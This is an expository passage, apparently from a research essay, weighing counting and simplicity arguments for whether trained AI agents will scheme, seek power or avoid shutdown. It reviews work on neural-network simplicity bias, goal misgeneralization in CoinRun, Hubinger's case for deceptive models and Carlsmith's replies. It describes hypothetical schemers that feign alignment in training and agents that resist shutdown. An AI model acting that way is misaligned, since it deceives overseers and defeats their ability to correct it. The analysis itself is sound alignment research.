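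Suppose the training data give the answer 0 for the inputs 00, 01 and 10. Two functions fit, "always 0" and AND. A learner that draws random weights until a draw fits the data will end up with "always 0" 12 times out of 13. On the remaining input, 11, this learner does much better than chance if "always 0" is the true rule and much worse if AND is. Averaged over the two rules, it is right half the time, as any learner would be.

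Relabelling can change a function's probability a great deal. Swapping the inputs 01 and 11 turns "copy x₁" into XOR, which the neuron can't compute. Other relabellings, such as exchanging x₁ and x₂ or flipping all four outputs, leave every probability unchanged. The bias therefore breaks some symmetries and preserves others, so one has to check which kind an argument relies on.

### Description length

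Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, express the bias in larger networks as an approximate upper bound:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f))

Here P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f, and K(f) is the length of f's shortest description. The constant a sets the strength of the bias, and the bound holds up to a constant factor. With a = 1, each extra bit in the shortest description halves the bound.

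The bound comes from the theory of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A computer fed random bits receives that program with probability 2^(−K), so strings with short programs appear often. Leonid Levin proved that a string's total probability, counting every program that prints it, exceeds 2^(−K) by at most a constant factor. Similar bounds describe many other systems that turn random inputs into outputs, though the evidence for neural networks is mainly experimental. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Mingard and colleagues use a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which gives a low score to a list of answers with many repeated patterns.

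The strength of the bias matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−K), the larger number of complex functions offsets their lower probability, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the bias is weaker and the probability is proportional to 2^(−K/2), the 2^10 functions of complexity 10 have a combined weight of 2^10 × 2^(−5) = 2^5. The 2^20 functions of complexity 20 have a combined weight of 2^20 × 2^(−10) = 2^10, which is 32 times as much. Each simple function is still more likely than each complex one, but a random network is much more likely to compute a complex function.

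### Measuring the bias

Mingard and colleagues tested this on functions with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. They used a network with ten layers of 40 units each, which can represent all of these functions, and drew its weights at random 100 million times. To vary the bias, they changed the standard deviation σ of the random weights. This works for networks whose units apply the tanh function, a smooth curve, to their input, because as σ rises these networks enter a "chaotic" regime in which their simplicity bias weakens.

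At σ = 1, the probability was spread almost evenly over levels of complexity, as expected from the cancellation. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that most random networks computed one.

They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that chose among them uniformly at random did no better than chance on the other half. On simple targets, the σ = 1 network made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 network. It typically learned functions somewhat simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network learned functions that were too complex. Both did badly on very complex targets. This is good evidence that the bias itself causes the generalisation, because the two networks had the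 same architecture and data and differed only in the spread of their initial weights.

Mingard and colleagues also compared the bias with an explicit limit on complexity, discarding every solution more complex than a chosen cutoff. For the learner that chose evenly, the error grew steadily as they raised the cutoff, because this let it choose more complex functions. For the σ = 1 network, raising the cutoff beyond the target's complexity made little difference, because training hardly ever reached the complex functions this made available.

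Raising σ also made networks generalise worse on larger tasks, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). When the experimenters replaced a quarter or half of the MNIST labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank. They couldn't calculate the full probabilities for these tasks, so the explanation rests on the results' resemblance to the seven-input case.

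*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard's 2025 Oxford doctoral thesis, extended the measurements to other architectures, including convolutional networks and a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. For each architecture, Mingard took 20 or 100 inputs from a standard dataset, drew 100 million sets of random weights, and ranked the resulting labellings by how often they appeared. Apart from the first few, their probabilities followed Zipf's law, so the thousandth most likely labelling was about a tenth as likely as the hundredth. If this law held exactly for all 2^128 functions in the seven-input case, the most likely function would have a probability of about 1/89, some 4 × 10^36 times the average. That ratio is larger than the majority of 3 × 10^29 to 1 in the four-pixel example, the largest count in favour of survival so far.

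Mingard also proves that a learner whose probabilities fall more slowly than Zipf's law can't bring its error on new examples down to zero, however much data it has. The proof covers a learner that applies Bayes' rule, and ordinary training only resembles that. A Zipfian distribution is not enough for learning. In one of Mingard's models, the probabilities follow Zipf's law but retain no information about the inputs, so the model's strong bias doesn't help it learn. Different architectures also rank the same labellings differently, so we can't tell which functions a network favors just from how unevenly it spreads its probability.

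### Does gradient descent follow the prior?

Networks are trained by gradient descent, not by drawing random weights until some fit the data. The distribution P(f) therefore predicts the result of training only if gradient descent arrives at the fitting functions in roughly the same proportions as random sampling does. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), an earlier paper by Mingard and three co-authors, examined whether it does. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of training, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. The experimenters trained networks repeatedly from different random starts, recorded how often each function appeared, and compared these frequencies with the probabilities from random sampling, counting only the functions that fit the training data.

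The two sets of probabilities correlated closely, and a tiny fraction of the functions accounted for most of the probability in both. The authors concluded that gradient descent is not the main source of a network's bias. On this view, the architecture makes simple functions common, and training just finds a common function that fits the data. The argument relies partly on approximations for infinitely wide networks, however, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that these don't apply directly to networks of practical size.

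Later experiments gave conflicting results. As Pakman and colleagues recount, Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and found that it generalised worse than a trained network. Yang and colleagues (2026) applied techniques from molecular simulation to larger training sets, and in many of their models the typical weights that fitted the data generalised about as well as carefully trained ones, or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of the amount of data.

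To test this, they needed random solutions that fit hundreds of training images. Such solutions are too rare to find by guessing, so they used a random walk through the possible weights that gradually steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited. They estimated how many weight settings produce each combination from how strongly the walk had to avoid it. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1. The table gives test accuracy for the smallest network. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and both datasets have ten categories, so guessing would score 10%.

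| Dataset and number of training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Random solutions did much better than guessing even with 30 images, so the architecture contributes a useful bias by itself. Gradient descent adds more, especially when data are scarce. Its advantage over random solutions mostly shrank as the data grew, though in one case it widened between 300 and 600 images. At 600 images, the advantage was still between 5 and 14 points across the three networks and two datasets. The 2020 conclusion therefore seems too strong for small training sets. Random weights may poorly predict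 what a trained network will do in situations its training hardly covered.

The training settings also affect which functions a network learns. In Mingard's thesis, functions had nearly the same order of probability under training in very small steps as under random weights, whereas larger steps concentrated the probability on even fewer functions. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, strengthened the simplicity bias in a simplified network with discrete weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this by proving that minimising the size of a network's weights strongly favours algorithmically simple functions. However, training with weight decay doesn't necessarily find the smallest weights that fit the data. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) notes that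 provable accounts of training's bias mostly apply to restricted settings and don't extend directly to deep networks.

### The volume behind a trained network

The exchange about counting arguments for scheming ended with a proposal to count parameter settings instead of functions, but nobody had such a count for real networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) took a step towards one in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* by estimating how much of the space of possible weights lies near a trained network and produces nearly the same behaviour.

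Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of the region around a network's trained weights where its predictions stay nearly the same. Their method starts at the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the predictions have changed by more than a small fixed amount, then repeats this in many directions. With millions of weights, the region is extremely long in a few directions and thin in most. Random directions nearly always miss the long ones, so the simple estimate is too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by sampling more often in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly.

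"Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random" estimates the chance of randomly drawing weights that behave like those of Pythia 31M, a small language model, at one in 10^360,000,000. Any particular trained network is astronomically improbable, so comparing networks is more informative than a single estimate. The paper compares two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, one trained normally and the other with an added incentive to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the sabotaged version generalised worse and ended up in a smaller region of equivalent weights. This is consistent with the idea that functions which generalise well occupy more of the space of possible weights. However, this is only one comparison, and the sabotaged network had the larger region for much of its training.

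Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample exactly in proportion to volume. They favour a weaker version, in which volume determines how often training ends in each broad region but not where it ends within that region. They also don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Even an exact figure would cover only the region around one network. To compare all the networks that pursue one kind of goal with all those that pursue another, researchers would have to add up the volumes of every such region for each kind.

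Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, approaches the same question by measuring how quickly the volume of weights around a solution shrinks as the allowed loss falls. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of the minimum. As c approaches zero, V(c) shrinks in proportion to c^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The weights with a loss below c fill a circle of area πc, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², because the second weight has no effect, they fill a strip of width 2√c, and λ is 1/2. Making c a hundred times smaller shrinks the circle a hundredfold but the strip only tenfold. So the more exactly the network has to fit the data, the more volume a solution with unused weights occupies relative to one that uses them all.

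This gives a mathematical reason why learning should favour solutions that leave much of the network free, and researchers have found λ useful as a measure of a network's complexity. But the theory describes learners that sample according to Bayes' rule, so it applies to gradient descent only as far as gradient descent resembles that sampling. Measurements also don't yet agree. Scherlis and Belrose found that volume shrank at the rate expected if every weight mattered, whereas earlier measurements of λ gave lower values. They suggest the difference arises because they measured changes in predictions instead of loss, or because they counted settings far from zero less heavily.

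### When the bias changes

The strength of simplicity bias varies between neural networks. Raising σ weakens it in tanh networks, but barely affects networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Teney and colleagues argue in *Neural Redshift* (2024) that each architecture favours a particular level of complexity, and that researchers can observe this level in untrained networks with random weights. The level is often low, but *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions a 2025 design whose special activation functions make a network favour complex functions.

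Work on transformers often measures simplicity by low sensitivity, meaning that flipping a single input bit seldom changes the output. The parity function, which outputs whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, has a short description but the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any bit changes the answer. XOR is parity on two bits, and the neuron in the example above couldn't compute it with any of its 36 settings. *Sometimes less is more* explains that parity is hard to learn because a network can't build it up from simpler correlations between the answer and a few of the relevant bits. It also reports a 2026 finding that transformers' simplicity bias is so extreme that researchers can construct noisy datasets on which transformers fail to learn.

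A function that is simple for a programmer may be complex for a network. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the programming language. Switching from one given language to another changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed constant. But for any particular string, one can choose two languages that make the difference as large as one likes. A claim that training favours simple solutions is thus incomplete without a measure of simplicity.

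Most of the evidence comes from small supervised tasks, where every training example has a correct answer. Mingard's thesis leaves open whether the results extend to reinforcement learning. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds to the simplicity bias networks already have with random weights.

### Functions are not goals

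All these experiments concern functions from inputs to outputs. An agent's policy is such a function, so a simplicity bias could apply to policies. It does not follow that training favours simple goals. The goal of winning at chess takes one sentence to describe, but the policy that achieves it against strong opponents is extremely complicated. Conversely, never moving is about as simple as a policy can be, and it is optimal for an agent that wants to stay where it is, one that gains nothing from any outcome, and one that gets a penalty for each step.

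A goal also leads to different policies in different environments, while P(f) is the probability of a single function f, which is one fixed list of answers. Inferring a bias over goals from a bias over functions requires knowing whether and how a network represents a goal, and how much of the network's complexity the goal accounts for.

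## Weighting the goals that training leaves open

Training rules out any goal that would have made the agent behave differently in training, but it usually leaves many goals that could lead to different behavior in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the counting argument to these goals. They conclude that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, provided that training is equally likely to produce each goal. That likelihood can change greatly if training is more likely to produce simple goals.

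### Counting the goals that fit

Krakovna and Kramar treat a learned goal as a reward for every state. A goal is training-compatible if the agent's actions in training were optimal for it. Suppose a company trains a robot in one warehouse, then moves it to another that has an off switch by the door. If the robot could not reach the new warehouse during training, the rewards its goal assigns to places there did not affect which actions were optimal. Shuffling those rewards among the new places therefore gives another training-compatible goal, so closure holds for the new states, whatever objectives people can write down. If the robot could have reached the new places but never did, shuffling could put a large reward within its reach, and its training behaviour would no longer be optimal.

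In the shutdown setting, the agent is in a new state where it can either shut down or do something else. The proof compares shutdown with a recurrent state, one the agent can keep returning to, such as a charging dock. The agent collects the shutdown reward once but collects the dock's reward on every visit. Let V be the number of visits to the dock, with later visits discounted by γ. If the agent reaches the dock in one step and stays there, and γ is 0.9, then V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

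Shutting down is worth γ × r(shutdown), and going to the dock is worth γ × r(dock) × V. Suppose V is 10 and the goal gives shutdown a reward of 50, the dock 4 and everything else 0. Leaving out the common factor γ, shutdown is worth 50 and the dock 40, so the robot shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 4 and the dock 500, so the robot goes to the dock. Whenever V is above 1, this swap turns a goal that favors shutdown into one that favors the dock. Shutdown must have had the higher reward to be the better choice, and after the swap the robot can collect that reward repeatedly at the dock.

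If n recurrent states pass this test, there are n such swaps. Each puts the high reward in a different place, so no two produce the same goal. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then guarantees that at least n/(n + 1) of the versions in each orbit avoid shutdown or produce a tie. With 999 such states, that is 99.9%. More states pass the test as the agent becomes more patient. When γ is 0.9, a place where the robot can stay passes if it is at most 22 steps away. When γ is 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

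In the Pac-Man examples, the agent received the reward for death at every step. Here the robot receives the shutdown reward only once, which favours staying on even if it has few options. If the dock were the only alternative, the theorem would guarantee only that the robot stays on in at least half of cases. But if both rewards were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the robot would shut down only when the shutdown reward was more than ten times the dock's, which happens 5% of the time. Part of the tendency to stay on therefore comes from the model's choice to give the shutdown reward only once.

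Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random, with equal probability, from the training-compatible goals.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

The ban on negative rewards matters because it excludes some goals that favor shutting down. If every state gives the robot a reward of −1, staying on forever totals −10 at γ = 0.9, whereas shutting down totals −1. Shuffling the rewards changes nothing, because they are all equal. But the uniform draw matters most, because it applies the even weighting premise to the goals that training leaves open.

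### What agents learned in CoinRun

Krakovna and Kramar illustrate training-compatible goals with CoinRun, a video game in which agents trained to collect a coin learned to go right instead. Langosco, Koch and colleagues put the coin in random places after training in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

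An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had become better at avoiding monsters and lava.

This is hard to reconcile with a uniform draw. Krakovna and Kramar describe two types of compatible goal in CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, but their formal definition lets a goal assign any rewards to the test levels. A goal drawn uniformly from the goals this definition allows would usually have nothing to do with coins or the end of the level, and an agent pursuing it would act arbitrarily. The agents instead extended a pattern from their training, and Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they repeated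 the training from different random starts.

The same thing happened in one of their maze experiments, where position couldn't serve as a clue. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Both "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" fit the training perfectly. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. They think training tends to favour stand-in goals that use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

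Their results also complicate the assumption that an agent learns a single goal. Their network had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. In CoinRun, the two learned to respond to different stand-ins for the coin.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses "goal-environment ambiguity" for goals that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. More varied training can reduce this ambiguity, as moving the coin in a few training levels did in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread across the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. But training must include levels where the true goal and the stand-in call for different actions, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls distinguishing levels, and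 the reward in those levels must be reliable. Krakovna and Kramar's agent faces its choice about shutdown in a part of the environment that training never covered.

### Replacing the uniform draw

A simplicity prior gives a goal less weight the longer its shortest description is. A common choice is a weight of 2^(−K) for a goal whose shortest description is K bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Experiments on small networks support roughly this kind of bias for functions, but extending it to goals is an assumption.

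Such a prior ties the rewards in new states to those in training. The rule "coins are worth 10 and everything else is worth nothing" covers 1,000 new states without additions. If one coin state and one empty state swap rewards, the rule needs two exceptions. Picking out one of 1,000 states takes about 10 bits, so the goal becomes about 20 bits longer and its weight falls by a factor of about a million. The new goal fits the training data equally well, so closure still holds, but even weighting fails.

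The rule also determines how the agent responds to shutdown. An agent that values only coins will avoid shutdown whenever it can reach a coin, while one whose rule is to do what the operator asks will shut down on request. Either rule could extend a pattern from training, so we can't tell from the simplicity prior alone whether shutdown avoidance becomes more or less likely.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one goal is 10 bits long and favours only shutdown, while a million others are each 30 bits long and each favour a single, different outcome that requires power. The shutdown goal has a weight of 2^(−10), or about 0.00098. The others have a combined weight of 1,000,000 × 2^(−30), or about 0.00093. The odds between shutdown and an outcome that requires power are therefore about even, even though a million times as many goals favour outcomes that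 require power.

If we add an 8-bit goal that also requires power, its weight is 2^(−8), or about 0.0039. That is four times the weight of the shutdown goal and more than four times the combined weight of the other million. The odds in favour of power become about 5 to 1.

The table gives the odds of a power-requiring goal for several strengths of bias.

| Weight of a goal of K bits | One shutdown goal against a million | With the 8-bit goal added |
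|---|---|---|
| The same for every goal | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1,000,001 to 1 |
| 2^(−K/2) | 977 to 1 | 979 to 1 |
| 2^(−K) | about 1 to 1 | about 5 to 1 |
| 2^(−2K) | 1 to 1.1 million | 16 to 1 |

The odds are even because it takes about 20 bits to pick out one of a million outcomes, which is also the difference in length between the shutdown goal and each of the others. Doubling the number of outcomes would double the number of goals but add a bit to each, leaving their combined weight unchanged. So when the weight is 2^(−K), extra outcomes raise the odds of power-seeking only if some of them can be described more briefly than by their place in a list.

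### Why the shortest goals matter most

The Kraft inequality limits how much weight a class of goals can gain from its size. Suppose each goal has its own binary description, and no description is the beginning of another, so that a computer can tell where each one ends. Then the sum of 2^(−K) over all goals, where K is the length of a goal's description in bits, is at most 1. There can be at most 256 goals with 8-bit descriptions, and a million goals can't all have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. As a class of goals grows, most of its new members must have long descriptions and therefore carry little weight. A single 8-bit goal weighs as much as about four million 30-bit goals.

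The inequality allows complex goals to outweigh a simple one if there are enough of them. There can be up to 2^30, or about a billion, goals of 30 bits, and together they would outweigh the 10-bit shutdown goal by about a thousand to one. *Sets Have Simple Members* (2011) notes that the same can happen with simplicity priors in general, then proves that such cases are exotic. Apart from small corrections, the combined weight of a finite set can greatly exceed that of its simplest member only if the set contains a lot of information about the halting problem (determining which programs eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve in general.

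Roughly, this is because an ordinary large set has a short description, so at least one member, such as the first on a list, is easy to describe too. A million goals that all take at least 30 bits to describe would be an unusual set. The corrections could matter for descriptions as short as those in the illustration, but for longer ones the theorem supports comparing the shortest description on each side instead of counting goals.

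### The case that simplicity favours power

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger makes this comparison among models that behave perfectly in training and fully understand what their developers want. One kind has the developers' objective written into it. Another has a pointer, an instruction to find out what the developers want and do it. A third, the deceptive model or schemer, has an unrelated long-term goal.

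Hubinger assumes that all these models need the same knowledge of the world and the same planning machinery, so they differ only in the length of the goal's description. Writing in a complicated objective takes many bits. A pointer to the objective takes fewer, but it has to point to the right thing. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will follow a person if one is there when it hatches. The deceptive model needs only the shortest long-term goal, whose description stays the same length however complicated the developers' objective is. Hubinger concludes that simplicity favours deception when the objective is complicated enough.

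A similar argument applies to time limits. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve each maths problem. "Solve the problem" is a natural goal for it to learn, and that goal has no time limit. But training would penalise the model for spending its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century. Developers could also train a model to choose fewer coins now over more coins later. This works best before the model understands that it is in training, because a schemer might turn down the later coins to protect its goal. Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's talk, adds that making a goal long-term may not be a small change, since the model must also be able to plan that far ahead.

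### Replies to the simplicity argument

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith grants that schemers can probably have simpler goals, since so many goals would motivate scheming, but he expects the advantage to be small. He also objects that people often leave "simple" undefined. It could refer to the length of a program that does what the network does, or to the number of weights the network uses to do it. Some people also call a goal "simple" when they only mean that training is likely to reach it. In that case, the claim that training favours simple goals is true by definition and provides no evidence about schemers.

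Carlsmith's main reply is that a capable model must already represent the concepts in question. A schemer can't imitate an honest assistant without understanding honesty. The relevant question is therefore how hard it is to make the model pursue a concept it already has. Carlsmith compares "pleasure" with "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it isn't obvious that someone who understands both needs more brainpower to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

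He then estimates how large the difference could be. If a model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can identify any of them. With one weight per bit, choosing a simpler goal saves about 50 weights at most, or one twenty-billionth of the weights in a trillion-weight model.

Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training responds to simplicity. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that simplicity matters because it frees weights for other uses, and freeing 50 weights out of a trillion would make almost no difference. But if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10^15. Hubinger leaves the size of the gap open, but suggests that 10 bits might be fairly easy to overcome, whereas 10,000 bits might require developers to rethink how they train models.

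In reply to the point about existing concepts, Hubinger also argues that a deceptive model need not store a description of what its developers want, because it can work this out each time it runs. If so, the weights may contain no such description for an honest model's goal to point to. The disagreement is partly about how much of a model's understanding is stored in its weights and how much it works out as it runs.

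Byrnes acknowledged, however, that the extra computation counts against schemers if training favours speed. A schemer has to conclude that behaving well now will serve its goal later, and keep checking whether the time has come to stop. Carlsmith imagines a model that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and spends ten of them, or about 0.1% of its computation, on deciding to play along. By his estimate, leaving a concept such as honesty out of the goal would save at most 0.0001% of the weights in a trillion-weight model. He guesses that the extra reasoning matters more, but says both effects could easily be too small to influence training. Scheming might also require extra weights, which would reduce its advantage in simplicity.

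Hubinger expects a bias towards fast models to offer less protection. He points to experiments in which the smallest models able to fit their training data did worst on new data, while larger ones did better. He therefore thinks developers who want models that generalise well will shift from favouring fast models to favouring simple ones.

If training strongly favoured simplicity and the shortest long-term goal happened to be "maximise hydrogen", training a model to collect gold coins could produce a hydrogen maximiser. Carlsmith doubts this, and the CoinRun agents learned goals closely related to their training, though they were far too limited to scheme. One could reply that training makes the concepts it uses easier to turn into goals, but this would also make the intended goal easier to learn.

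*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests that a bias towards simplicity might even correct developers' mistakes. Human feedback contains errors, and a model would need a complicated rule to fit every one. The simplest rule that fits the feedback well might be the behaviour the developers intended. This is a conjecture, and it depends on the errors not following a simple pattern. If people consistently reward answers that merely look good, producing such answers may be a simpler rule than the intended behaviour. So it remains unclear which side of the argument a bias towards simplicity supports, and the answer may differ between training tasks.

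### When power costs nothing

One reason to prefer power doesn't depend on how the goals are weighted. Suppose there were also a ghost in Pac-Man's corridor, so that he could still choose death after going right, and the extra steps carried no penalty. Going right would keep the option he has on the left and add two fruits. The best of three outcomes can't be worse than any one of them, so going right is at least as good for every version of his goal. This holds for each goal separately, so it doesn't matter which goals are simple or how often training produces them.

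Christian Tarsney proves a general form of this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. If one position lets an agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that another does, any agent that maximises expected utility can do at least as well from the first position. But it won't necessarily choose that position. If training produced only goals for which death is the best outcome, Pac-Man would have no reason to go right, because he could die equally well by going left. To show that agents are strictly more likely to choose the position with more options, Tarsney has to assume that goals which benefit from the extra options have some chance of occurring.

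Some kinds of power benefit every agent that prefers some outcomes to others. Suppose an agent faces a 40% chance of a cherry, a 30% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of death. It then gains a resource that lets it move 5 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If the agent values the cherry at 10, the apple at 5 and death at 0, it can raise its expected utility from 5.5 to 6. If it values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, it can raise its expected utility from 5 to 5.5.

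Gallow objects that if power means being able to pursue one's ends at no cost, then power is useful by definition, which is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the result also applies to agents that have to take risks. The agent that prefers the cherry would accept any risk of death below about 8% to get the resource, because 6 × (1 − 0.08) is still more than 5.5. How much risk an agent will accept depends on its goal, but every agent that strictly benefits from the resource will accept some.

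Tarsney thinks survival roughly fits this pattern, since a surviving agent could usually do nothing and get much the same result as if it had died. This would not be true of an agent that valued being shut down and could not shut itself down later. Most real choices also close off some options while opening others, so one position rarely offers everything that another does.

When neither of two positions includes the other, even perfect symmetry among outcomes may not settle which position agents will prefer. Suppose the first position lets an agent rule out any one of three outcomes, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 prefers the first position, which gives it an expected value of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that values one outcome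 at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the second, which gives it 3/5 rather than 1/2. Permuting the outcomes changes neither preference. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

The prediction is more useful when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. An agent might still decline it if seeking it required great sacrifices or if the agent could expect an excellent result without it. When an agent has many strong rivals, so that none of them has a realistic chance of that much control and trying to gain it is dangerous, we can infer much less about what the agent will do from the usefulness of power.

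## Architecture, representation and exploration

Relabelling the rewards and training again can show whether a training procedure is neutral, whatever goals the agents learn. Alexander Turner turned this test into a formal criterion. The result depends on the network's architecture, how outcomes are represented to it, and which outcomes the agent encounters in training.

### The training retargetability criterion

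Let P(A | u) be the probability that training with reward function u produces an agent that brings about something in A. This probability covers all the chance events in training, including the random initial weights. Suppose that φ is one of the swaps that carry the smaller set A into the larger set B. Turner's criterion requires

P(A | u) ≤ P(φA | φu)

for each of these swaps and for every u in a set of reward functions that is closed under permutation. This is the one-sided form of neutrality, with a whole training procedure in place of a single decision, so at least as many versions of each reward function favour B as favour A.

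Turner works through an example with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring. The agent can go up for candy, right for chocolate or down for a hug. All the estimates start at −100. On each trial the agent picks an action at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that ε is 0.1, that only the hug earns a reward, and that the agent replaces an action's estimate with the reward it just received for that action.

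On the first trial all the estimates are equal, so the agent misses the hug with probability 2/3. The action it took now has an estimate of 0, which beats −100, so from then on it goes down only when it picks at random, with probability 0.1/3 per trial. The probability that it never goes down in 100 trials is

2/3 × (1 − 0.1/3)^99 ≈ 0.023

The agent therefore learns to go down about 97.7% of the time, and up and right about 1.2% of the time each. If the reward moves to the candy, the agent learns to go up 97.7% of the time. Swapping the rewards between outcomes swaps the learned probabilities in exactly the same way, so the procedure is neutral.

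Neutrality doesn't require the agent to learn well. After a single trial, it would repeat whichever action it had tried, and each outcome would have a probability of 1/3 wherever the reward was. Neutrality fails when some outcomes are harder to find than others. In Turner's second version, the agent has a trillion actions, of which two lead to the chocolate and the rest are split equally between the candy and the hug. The agent learns to get the candy more than 99% of the time when the reward is there. If the reward is on the chocolate instead, the agent will almost certainly never find it, and will end up with the candy or the hug about equally often.

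The effect on the counting argument depends on which outcomes require power. Suppose the candy is within reach and the other two outcomes are in a storeroom. If the reward is equally likely to be on any of the three, the agent enters the storeroom about half the time, compared with two thirds in the three-action version. If the chocolate is the one within reach instead, the agent almost always enters the storeroom. With unlimited training, the agent would try every action and the procedure would be neutral again.

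### Equivariant learning

A learning algorithm is equivariant under a transformation if transforming its inputs transforms what it learns in the same way. Write L(D)(x) for the prediction that the algorithm makes about input x after training on data D. It is equivariant under a transformation τ if

L(τD)(τx) = L(D)(x)

When the initial weights are random, the two sides need only have the same probability distribution.

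Fully connected networks are equivariant under permutations of their inputs. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input value by a separate weight and adds up the results. With weights (2, −1, 3) and pixel values (1, 0, 5), for instance, the total is 17, and swapping the first and third entries in both lists leaves it unchanged. So if someone scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way, a network with its first-layer weights scrambled to match gives the same outputs as the original network gave on the original images. If the initial weights are independent draws from one distribution, the scrambled weights are as likely as the original ones. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight in proportion to its pixel's value, so the two networks still match after every step. A fully connected network therefore learns just as well from scrambled photographs as from ordinary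 ones.

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights across the image, so each unit in the first layer takes input from only a few neighbouring pixels. Scrambling the image separates these neighbours, and rearranging the weights in the grid cannot make up for this, so convolutional networks are not equivariant under permutations of pixels. They have a built-in bias towards patterns that depend on nearby pixels.

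This preference can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. An equivariant learner does equally well on every transformed version of a task, so it can't be especially good at the version people care about. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) gives an example in which the input is d random numbers and the label depends on whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second. Permuting the inputs gives a similar task with a different half. If d is 1,000, there are almost 2^995 ways to choose the half. Each label supplies at most one bit, so a learner with no preference among the possible halves needs at least 995 examples to identify the right one. For another task, which resembles classifying textures, the paper proves that any learner with this symmetry needs a number of examples at least proportional to d. A convolutional network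 can learn that task from a fixed number of examples, however large d is.

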